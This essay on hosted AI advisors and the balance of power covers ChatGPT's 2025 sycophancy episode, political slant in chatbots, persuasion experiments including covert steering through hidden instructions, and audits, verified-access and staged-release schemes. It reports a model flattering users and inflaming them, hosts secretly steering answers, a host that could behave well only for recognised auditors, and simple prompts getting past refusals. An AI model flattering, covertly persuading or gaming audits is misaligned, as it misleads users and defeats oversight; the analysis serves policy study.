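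All of this came out quickly because it was so clumsy, with South Africa coming up in a conversation about sinuses. A host that wanted to steer people would presumably avoid raising a topic where it was so obviously out of place.

In April 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic, apparently by accident. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The updated model told people what they wanted to hear, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

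Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But it did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI therefore released it on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the company had seen enough to change the model's hidden instructions, and the next day it began to restore the old version. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

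One company accidentally changed the manner of an advisor with half a billion users for several days. A former OpenAI safety researcher pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the change broke the company's own published rules. The company fixed the problem within days, which it couldn't have done if it had released the model as open weights instead of hosting it. More worryingly, users preferred the worse model. A tenant whose advisor praises her weak case may turn down a good settlement and still rate the advisor highly.

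### Slanted advice on how to vote

An advisor can lean one way even if no one has secretly told it to. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports a test by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University that covered nearly 500 races in the American midterms. When two models were made to name one candidate in each race, Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time.

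Voters would not normally see such answers. The researchers used the developer interface (API), and the consumer apps refused the question, although Parikh says simple prompts got around the refusal. OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect ordinary use, which is fair, since few people forbid their advisor to give a qualified answer.

The most useful part of the test covered just 30 races, with web search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, so its leaning seems to come from training. Grok declined to choose in 27, which suggests that its leaning came mainly from search results. With search on, it cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers and the social network X in 41%. An auditor can therefore find where a slant comes from by switching off parts of the system. The researchers also found about 1,240 extra tokens (chunks of text) in a request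 to Grok that they could neither see nor remove. These may have been instructions, in which case publishing Grok's prompts in 2025 did not show outsiders all of its instructions.

During Japan's lower house election of February 2026, five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to which sources the models could reach. A party or newspaper that blocks AI systems from its website may drop out of the advice. In a Danish test described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), some models never suggested the Conservatives or Venstre, both large established parties, as a first choice, and users could not see why.

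### Advertising, logs and access

Advertisers have an obvious reason to want influence over advice. Stocker and Lehr expect them to move money from websites to AI developers as people stop visiting the websites. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, it promised to label them and keep them from affecting the answers. Testers could check whether adverts affect the answers by asking the same questions with and without them. Roy Austin, Meta's former vice president for civil rights, writes in Tech Policy Press that paying to avoid adverts is "not much better". It would also leave the poorest users with the version most exposed to advertisers' influence.

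Logs are a problem even if the host is honest. From May to September 2025, a US court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. A tenant who told her advisor that she could hold out for only two more weeks would have had no control over how long the company kept that message. Abuse of logs is also the hardest kind of abuse for outsiders to detect, because it doesn't change the advisor's answers.

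Hosts also decide how much computing power each user gets. A host could give the tenant a quicker, shallower answer the day before her hearing, and she would have nothing to compare it with.

Companies have withdrawn access for several reasons:

- **A regulator's order.** OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. It restored the service about four weeks later, with changes to its privacy terms.
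- **Geopolitics.** In July 2024 OpenAI started blocking developers in China and other countries it doesn't support from using its models.
- **Competition.** In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, at a few days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. The access came back after another company bought it instead.

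None of these companies did anything unusual, since businesses choose their customers all the time. But an advisor meant to keep power balanced can't be treated as an ordinary product, because the company hosting it could switch off a union's account in the week of a strike, and a government could order the company to do so.

### How well chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on persuasion by chatbots. 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved people's agreement by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling the model to be persuasive. With one of the models, over a third of the effect remained a month later.

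Training after the basic stage affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, while using ten times the computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a host that trained its advisor to win arguments would probably also make its advice worse.

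*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found larger effects on support for candidates than video adverts usually have. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which had 14,779 participants, AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Its effects on opinions did not predict its effects on behaviour, so a shift in opinion may not produce a matching shift in votes.

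AI is also more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including world champions who had researched the issues in advance. Its advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching.

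In all of these experiments, somebody had arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a chatbot's host could do in secret. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted in naturally.

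| | Eight weeks of hidden steering | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

The one-point change could be due to chance. Hidden steering had so little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40% of the people in the steered group never saw the argument. Those who did usually saw a sentence or two. Steered users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

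This is reassuring about elections, but I think less so about an advisor. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to bring up its subject in conversations about something else, whereas a tenant facing eviction raises the subject herself, every day for a month, and wants a long answer. In a side experiment closer to her case, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly gave some of them a rosy picture and others a balanced one. The rosy version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the main experiment, and much of that shift remained three weeks later.

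The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could retrain the model, which had a stronger effect in the 2025 experiment. But the researchers paid people to use the chatbot often and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so steering on abortion or immigration would probably achieve even less.

### What one slanted host could do to an election

If 40% of voters in a two-party election consult the same advisor, and its slanted answers make 2% of them switch from one party to the other, 0.8% of all votes change sides. If four hosts each serve a quarter of those users and only one slants its answers, 0.2% do. Each switched vote changes the gap between the parties by two votes, because one party loses a vote and the other gains it.

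| Voters who use the slanted host | Share of them who switch | Votes moved | Change in the gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4 points |
| 40% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.8 points |

The last row uses the one-point effect from Velez and colleagues, although they measured it for a policy, not a party. Any of these shifts could decide a very close election but would not change the result of most others. A host could have more effect by concentrating on a few marginal districts.

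Four hosts protect voters only if their slants differ. If all four were trained on similar text, or if the same government pressures all of them, the total goes back to 0.8%. Opposite slants, like those of Grok and GPT in the American test, would partly cancel out in the national total. Individual voters would still get one-sided advice, and they might choose the host that already agrees with them.

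### Competing hosts

Competition weakens most of a host's means of control, because a user who dislikes its price, adverts or answers can leave. Zuckerberg also wants several leading labs whose models have different values, so that they can check each other. The tenant could ask two advisors whether to settle, and examine the question more closely if they disagree.

Switching advisors has to be easy, though. After a year, an advisor has information that a new one would lack about a user's case, her finances and how she likes things explained. Velez and colleagues had their recruits ask the AI they already used to write a handoff document for the new one. A scheme could require every host to produce such a document on request. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to make switching between online services easier too, provided the services don't block them.

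Competition costs money because several companies have to train and run similar models, and a small host may not be able to afford one near the frontier. It also encourages companies to give users what they like, which in April 2025 included flattery. Brookings, which tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, warns that the market could split along ideological lines. Four apps that rent the same model count as one host for training purposes.

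### Public hosts and national schemes

Existing national schemes differ in who controls them. Under Malta's one-year deal for ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI keeps nearly all the control. If 100,000 people wanted to continue at $20 a month, long the standard American price, they or the government would have to pay $24 million a year, which gives OpenAI a strong position when the deal ends. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which started in September 2025, set out to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students free AI tools, with OpenAI as its first major supplier. Estonia chose the users and trained the teachers, but it too relied on a model that someone else could change.

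Switzerland built its own model, Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its weights, training data and code are all public, so outsiders can check what went into it, which they can't do with any of the leading commercial models. But it performed about as well as open models from the year before, so choosing it for independence means accepting a much less capable model. Recent versions of Singapore's SEA-LION models fall somewhere in between, adapting open models from Google and Alibaba to Southeast Asian languages. This is far cheaper than building a model from scratch, but any slant in the original training may carry over.

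Neither Apertus nor SEA-LION is an advisor that the whole population uses. Releasing a model costs much less than answering a nation's questions every day, and most people can't use model weights without an app. A country that wants both independence and mass use would have to pay for its own model and for a public service that runs it.

A public host also gives the state control over the advisor. State access to the logs is the greatest danger, because the state can prosecute the people whose questions it reads. Private hosting doesn't remove the risk of state control. An opinion piece in The New Republic argues that the US government can already control what chatbots tell voters, through its purchasing and its attacks on "woke" AI companies. A public host would be safer under an independent board with funding fixed for several years, as some public broadcasters have, though governments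 have taken control of broadcasters too.

### Open weights and outside audits

Open weights remove most of these controls, at least for people who run the model at home and write its instructions themselves. The developer still has influence through training, including any hidden loyalties it gave the model. The main drawback is misuse, including for persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a model small enough for a laptop and added a system that picked its most persuasive reply. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, as much as a version of GPT-4o. Open weights would therefore stop one host from steering everyone, but they would also let thousands of people run a persuasive chatbot that no host can shut down.

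Audits try to catch abuse without changing how the advisor is hosted. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, where outsiders can find it. Auditors would send the same questions to every host each week and look for changes, which users who asked only once would not notice. States United's *AI and Elections* found one this way while studying answers to election questions. Around 2 February 2026, Google's AI began replacing written answers with bare lists of links, apparently more often for elections than for other subjects.

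The more carefully a host hides its steering, the more conversations or accounts an auditor needs to detect it. The steered chatbot in the field experiment mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who imitated ordinary users would need 87 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and more to show that it came up unusually often. If a host steered only one user in a hundred, an auditor with 100 randomly chosen accounts would have a 63% chance of including at least one steered account, and would need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance.

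Auditing with real accounts is harder, because answers also differ between users for innocent reasons. An MIT team studying how AI answers about elections vary by user told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias. A host could also recognise the auditors and behave well for them, or ban them under terms of service that forbid automated use. Auditors therefore need a legal right to test, funding that doesn't come from the host, and access to the advisor's instructions and training rewards. Even then, auditing the advisor's answers won't show who reads the logs of users' conversations.

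### A duty of loyalty

A legal duty of loyalty would require an advisor's host to act in the user's interest and avoid undisclosed conflicts, much as a lawyer may not secretly take money from the other side. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed something like this for online companies years before ChatGPT, calling them "information fiduciaries". Under such a duty, the host of a tenant's advisor could not take money from a landlords' association to recommend settling, or pass on the tenant's plans.

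Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies already owe loyalty to their shareholders, who profit from the advertising and data collection that harm users. A law could resolve that conflict by putting users first, but it would then forbid part of the business that pays for free access, and somebody else would have to pay instead.

Proof is also difficult because a tenant who got slightly worse advice will usually never find out, just as Anthropic's employees didn't notice which of them had the weaker bargaining agent. Stocker and Lehr argue that transparency solves only part of the problem, and that governance depends on measurements that can detect when an AI is working for somebody else. A regulator would probably have to bring the cases, using evidence from audits.

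The duty could also backfire. A host that fears lawsuits may refuse to discuss evictions, or add so many warnings that its advice is hard to use. To prevent this, the law could punish disloyalty much more severely than honest mistakes. The duty would also need exceptions, so that a host doesn't have to be loyal to a user who is planning a massacre.

### Private modes and what they hide

Meta promises a private mode in which even Meta couldn't read the conversations, and compares it to WhatsApp's encryption. The comparison is a little misleading, because WhatsApp's servers only pass on messages they can't open, while an advisor has to read a question to answer it.

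One way to keep the host from reading a user's questions is to run the model on the user's own device, which limits how good the model can be. The other is to run it in a sealed part of a server's processor. The user's device checks that the sealed part is running the software the host has published, then sends a question encrypted so that only the sealed part can read it. The answer comes back encrypted too. The user still has to trust the maker of the chip and the experts who inspected the software. If the advisor searches the web, the sites it visits may also learn something about the question.

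A private mode protects people from misuse of logs, which is especially valuable for unions, journalists and opponents of the government. It does not protect them from slanted training or biased sources.

A private mode also hides criminals. Zuckerberg wants labs to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but he doesn't explain how Meta could do that for conversations it can't read. Such a mode would have concealed the Russian and Iranian propagandists whom OpenAI caught.

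Refusals can still work, because the filter can run inside the sealed part along with the model, but the host can no longer notice someone who keeps trying. The sealed part could count refusals on the most dangerous subjects and report only that number. Suppose the host then switched off private mode for that account after three refusals and blocked further questions on the subject. Someone with a 1% chance of getting past the filter on each attempt would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 63% if he could make 100 attempts. He could open more accounts, so the host would have to limit private mode to people who have proved who they are, which some dissidents would be afraid to do.

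## Ways to stage or limit access, and signs of whether it works

A host that checks people's identity before giving them a private mode could use the same check to decide who gets which capabilities, and when. This allows many schemes between a monopoly, where one company or government keeps the best advisor, and unrestricted access, where everyone gets every capability on the first day. Each of these schemes leaves somebody ahead for a while, so a designer needs to know who that is, how long the lead lasts and what would end it.

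### A head start for defenders

The best-documented head start for defenders is Project Glasswing, a bug-hunting programme that found flaws faster than people could fix them. Anthropic announced on 7 April that eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview to defend their systems (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic did not plan to release the model publicly. It offered up to $100 million of free use and promised to report what it learned within 90 days.

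Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes sense because one repair by a big software supplier protects all the small customers who install it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

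The public got a related model, Fable 5, on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. In the earlier example with 950 flaws, half of the remaining flaws are fixed every 43 days. If only defenders know about them for the first 63 days, 344 are still open when attackers find them. A five-day head start would leave 876 open, and a six-month one about 50. These figures are optimistic, since most organisations can install a repair only after somebody else has written it.

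The main objection is that a head start is a form of exclusive access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. None of the launch partners Anthropic named is a court, a legislature or a news organisation, and several are among the richest companies in the world. Partners were supposed to use Mythos Preview for security, but it is a general-purpose model and could presumably also have helped them plan a takeover or a lawsuit. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work.

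Competition limits how long a head start can last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The next big head start was much shorter. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went to approved security organisations first and would reach paying customers "in the coming days", although OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

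### Fuller answers for verified users

Fable 5 passed some risky questions about biology and hacking to an older model, so the public didn't get everything Mythos could do. This is the second kind of design, in which everyone uses much the same advisor but verified users get fuller answers in dangerous fields.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a model's answers can depend on the user's level of access. An ordinary user who asks for code that demonstrates a known flaw gets a refusal and an offer of safer help, such as a tool that checks which systems need the fix. A verified defender gets the code. Only the most permissive version of the model will try the code on a live system. A scheme in other fields could similarly give everyone advice but let only verified users have an agent carry it out.

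Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026, and individuals can apply only for the lowest. They need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The higher levels admit only organisations, with up to 75 users at the middle level and 25 at the top. The top level covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing are moving to this level. At OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key for Daybreak Blue, and can't apply for Daybreak Red. A tenants' union that uses the free version of either service would have to pay before it could apply, while a bank's security team could apply for the highest levels.

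Verified access can keep people with private access only slightly ahead of the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. On one test of scientific research, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%. A tenant asking about her lease should lose almost nothing from such restrictions, whereas during the first two months of Glasswing she could not use that class of model at all.

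The restrictions can also last longer than planned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said on 1 September that a few testers would get the model's advanced security abilities first, and Daybreak Blue members afterwards. More than two months later, OpenAI still offered those members only the standard version of Astra and said it was working on expanding their access. OpenAI expects access to broaden as it gets better at verifying people and monitoring misuse, but has set no date. Without a deadline, people with early access keep their advantage until OpenAI widens access or an open model catches up.

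The number of people a programme can safely verify depends on the field. Suppose one in 10,000 verified users is dishonest or has lost control of their account, and each such case has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a catastrophe. With 200,000 verified users, there would be 20 such cases and about an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe. With 2,000 users, the chance would be about 0.2%. Computer security needs far more than 2,000 users. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the best tools. A large programme may be acceptable in computer security because a single successful attack does less harm, but the most dangerous parts of biology need a much smaller one.

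Verified users also give up some privacy, since both companies normally keep records of what those users ask. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Early access for courts, opposition parties and the press

Institutions that keep powerful people in check could instead get new models first. This would go further than the Forethought report on coups, which recommends giving them the same access as a head of state if public release is too risky. A national audit office could then examine a year of government contracts for signs of trouble, and opposition parties could prepare for the ways a president might abuse emergency powers. Most of this work is reading and planning, so an AI that only advises would be enough.

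The closest existing example is access for government testers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British bodies that evaluate AI models so they could test its hacking abilities and safeguards. This access helps them evaluate the model, but it doesn't help anyone limit a government's power.

Whoever chooses the recipients has a lot of influence. A government could recognise only friendly newspapers. Published criteria would help, with a lottery if too many newsrooms meet them. Political parties are a harder case because they also want power. All parties in parliament, including the governing party, should get the advisor on the same day, but new parties and independent candidates would still be at a disadvantage. If an election falls within the head start, releasing the advisor to everyone at once would be fairer.

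The institutions on the list would hold the advantage for a fixed period, say 60 days, until the public release. Hundreds of politicians and journalists can't keep a secret well, so the early version should leave out the dangerous parts of hacking and biology. People who aren't on the list, such as tenants, get no help from this design until the public release. It also has little effect on an AI company that keeps a better model for itself, unless the rules cover models the company never sells.

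### An equal allowance of computing

Every person could also get the same monthly allowance of computing on the best public model. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, and twice as much for a faster version. An allowance of 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, enough for about 75,000 words of advice, would cost $8 a month per person. Covering 340 million Americans would cost about $33 billion a year, though a buyer of that size would surely get a discount.

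The effect of giving everyone an allowance of AI advice depends on whether people may buy more. Meta's planned combination of a free version and an auction would give everyone a minimum and let the landlord pay for extra. If nobody could buy more, the number of people on each side would matter more than their money. A landlord with 20 employees would have 20 allowances, while 500 tenants who pooled theirs would have 25 times as much. The rules would have to forbid selling allowances, or tenants behind on the rent would probably sell theirs to the landlord.

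A strict limit would also slow some attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the simulated company network cost $168 each, or 21 months of an $8 monthly allowance. But one dangerous answer about biology would cost almost nothing, so the advisor would still need to refuse such questions.

A limit on the hosted advisor would mostly hold back people who can't afford servers, because a company with its own servers can run an open model and ignore the allowance. Ending that advantage would mean controlling data centres and chips, which would give whoever controlled them a great deal of power.

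### Early access for the government

Under Zuckerberg's proposal for Meta and other labs, the government would see unfinished models during training, and the public would get the finished ones without delay. He prefers close cooperation to a fixed review schedule, so the government's head start would have no set length. Unfinished models are usually weaker than finished ones, but the government could have months to learn how to use them.

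The United States already has a voluntary scheme for staging access to AI models. President Trump signed the order for it on 2 June 2026, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers are asked to give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. An earlier outline had suggested 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Some operators of critical infrastructure would also get limited early access.

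Outsiders can't judge how well this framework works. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration would not publish the framework, its thresholds or the list of "trusted partners" with early access. The framework was still secret in mid-October. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers. The agency wants access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) says it is also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

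The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order creates no mandatory licensing. But ten days after the order, and three days after Fable 5's release, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that, to comply, the company had to switch off both models for all customers. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood it to be about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government later approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. A foreign hospital that relied on either model for security had no say in these decisions.

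Early access to a model gives the executive branch an advantage over courts, opposition parties and citizens until the company releases the model to the public. If the company never releases it, the advantage may not end. A safer arrangement would let the government use early models only to find and repair flaws, and would let a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition read the records of what officials asked the models.

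### Comparing the designs

| Design | Protection from misuse | Protection from domination | Dependence on a trusted gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder keeps the best advisor | Good against outsiders, none against the holder | None | Total |
| Defenders first | Good for computer systems if repairs keep up, little in biology | Weak during the head start, when large firms are ahead | High, as the developer picks the defenders |
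| Fuller answers for verified users | Good as long as verification and filters hold | Fairly good if the restricted subjects stay few | High, with no natural end |
| Courts, parties and the press first | Good only if the early version omits dangerous subjects | Strong against a government, weak for tenants | Moderate, with fixed criteria |
| Equal computing | Slows large automated attacks, but doesn't stop a single dangerous answer | Good among the host's users, weak against owners of data centres | High, as the host measures everyone's use |
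| Government first | Good if officials use the time for repairs | Poor, and harmful under a leader who wants more power | Very high |
| Unrestricted access | Poor | Good where people can respond in time | Low with open weights |

A scheme can combine several of these. It could release general advice to everyone at once, restrict the dangerous parts of hacking and biology to verified users, and give opposition parties and courts any strategic advice the government gets early.

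### What a scheme should publish

An AI host can report a billion users even if tenants lose to landlords as often as before. Someone independent should therefore collect or check figures that reflect the balance of power, such as how often tenants lose.

One sign of whether access is working is the delay between the best private and public models. For each model, developers should publish the dates when their staff, outsiders and the public each started using it, and list any subjects on which the public version is still restricted. One date isn't enough, because Mythos Preview, for example, was announced 63 days before Fable 5, but many partners had already had it for several weeks when it was announced. Comparisons of open and closed models, which put the gap at about three months in December 2026, leave out such private use. The host should publish the results of its mock negotiations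 and hearings alongside these dates.

Measures of use by income and region should count people who got help with a real problem rather than accounts. For evictions, a useful figure is the share of tenants facing eviction who consulted the advisor before the deadline to respond. Surveys are a better source than the host's records, because a host shouldn't need to know its users' incomes.

The results of disputes between strong and weak parties are the most direct evidence. Courts could publish how many tenants kept their homes, how many never responded, and how long cases took and what they cost, so that people don't mistake a cheaper process for a fairer one. Detecting a small effect takes many cases. If 10% of tenants win without the AI advisor and 12% win with it, a study would need about 3,800 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it assigned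 the advisor by courthouse instead of by tenant.

Refusal rates should be available separately for free, paid, verified and government users, and for different languages and countries. Anthropic acknowledges that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. But people complain only when they know they missed something, so testers should also compare the answers each type of account gets.

When harm is traced to the advisor, investigators need to ask whether it gave the attacker anything an ordinary search would not have. They should count failed attempts too, because disasters are too rare to learn from. Even if attacks happened once a year on average, two years without one would be unsurprising (the chance is about 14%). If the model's weights are open, there may be no records to trace.

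### The AI Power Disparity Index

A proposed AI Power Disparity Index is meant to track the wider balance of power, much as other indices track democracy or human development. It would start with four groups (technology companies, governments, universities and civil society) and describe the power each has over each of the others. This would include a group's resources, such as data or money, how it can use them, and which of the other group's actions it can influence and by how much. It would also include what the group gives up to exert that influence and what the other would lose by refusing.

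A useful measure of an advice scheme is how hard it is for people to refuse terms they are offered. If a tenant can now reject her landlord's terms without spending months in court, she has more power over the outcome, even if she settles and her case isn't counted in win rates.

The index is still only a concept and has no data. Experts from each group would first have to agree on what to measure, through several rounds of anonymous surveys. Some of the likely measures are crude, such as counting a company's press releases to estimate its political influence. The four groups are also too broad to capture a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, or to distinguish a president from a court, since both belong to "government". A single total could improve because universities got more computing power, even if one agency had gained a secret model. Separate scores would be more useful than one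 total, but even they couldn't show whether the advisor had caused a change.

### When to widen, narrow or stop access

Whoever runs the scheme should decide in advance which indicator levels will change access, because after an attack or just before an election, everyone has reasons to interpret the numbers in their own favour. The thresholds below are rough judgements that a regulator would have to adjust.

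| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| An open model already gives the same answers | Widen, since the restriction now mostly hinders honest users |
| Organisations have installed repairs for 90% of the serious flaws a model found | Widen access to that model's security advice |
| Free users, or one region, get far more wrongful refusals | Widen by correcting the filter for them |
| The private lead grows in two reports in a row | Widen public access sooner, and limit the company's own use until then |
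| Stolen or resold verified accounts turn up in attacks | Narrow that level until verification improves |
| Weaker parties do worse after getting the advisor | Narrow the advice that misled them, and add human help |
| The advisor gives real help to an attempt at mass killing | Stop answers on that subject for everyone |
| Auditors find that the advisor secretly works against its users | Stop the service until an outside team has found the cause |

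Stopping public access can concentrate power if insiders keep theirs. The American directive in June covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, so it didn't stop the company's American employees or the US government from using the models. An emergency stop should apply to them too, except for the few people investigating the problem. It should also come with published reasons and a deadline for review. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

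Some of these signs will conflict. If misuse grows and insiders' lead over the public does too, narrowing public access would reduce misuse but widen that lead. The scheme could then restrict public access only on the subject where the misuse occurs, and give courts, auditors and opposition parties everything else that insiders have.

Once a model's weights are public, access to it can only widen. A cautious scheme would therefore offer each new model through a hosted service first and publish its weights only after the figures used to judge the scheme had stayed good for, say, six months. By then the open version would no longer be close to the frontier, but the people who rely on it would have an advisor that nobody can take away.
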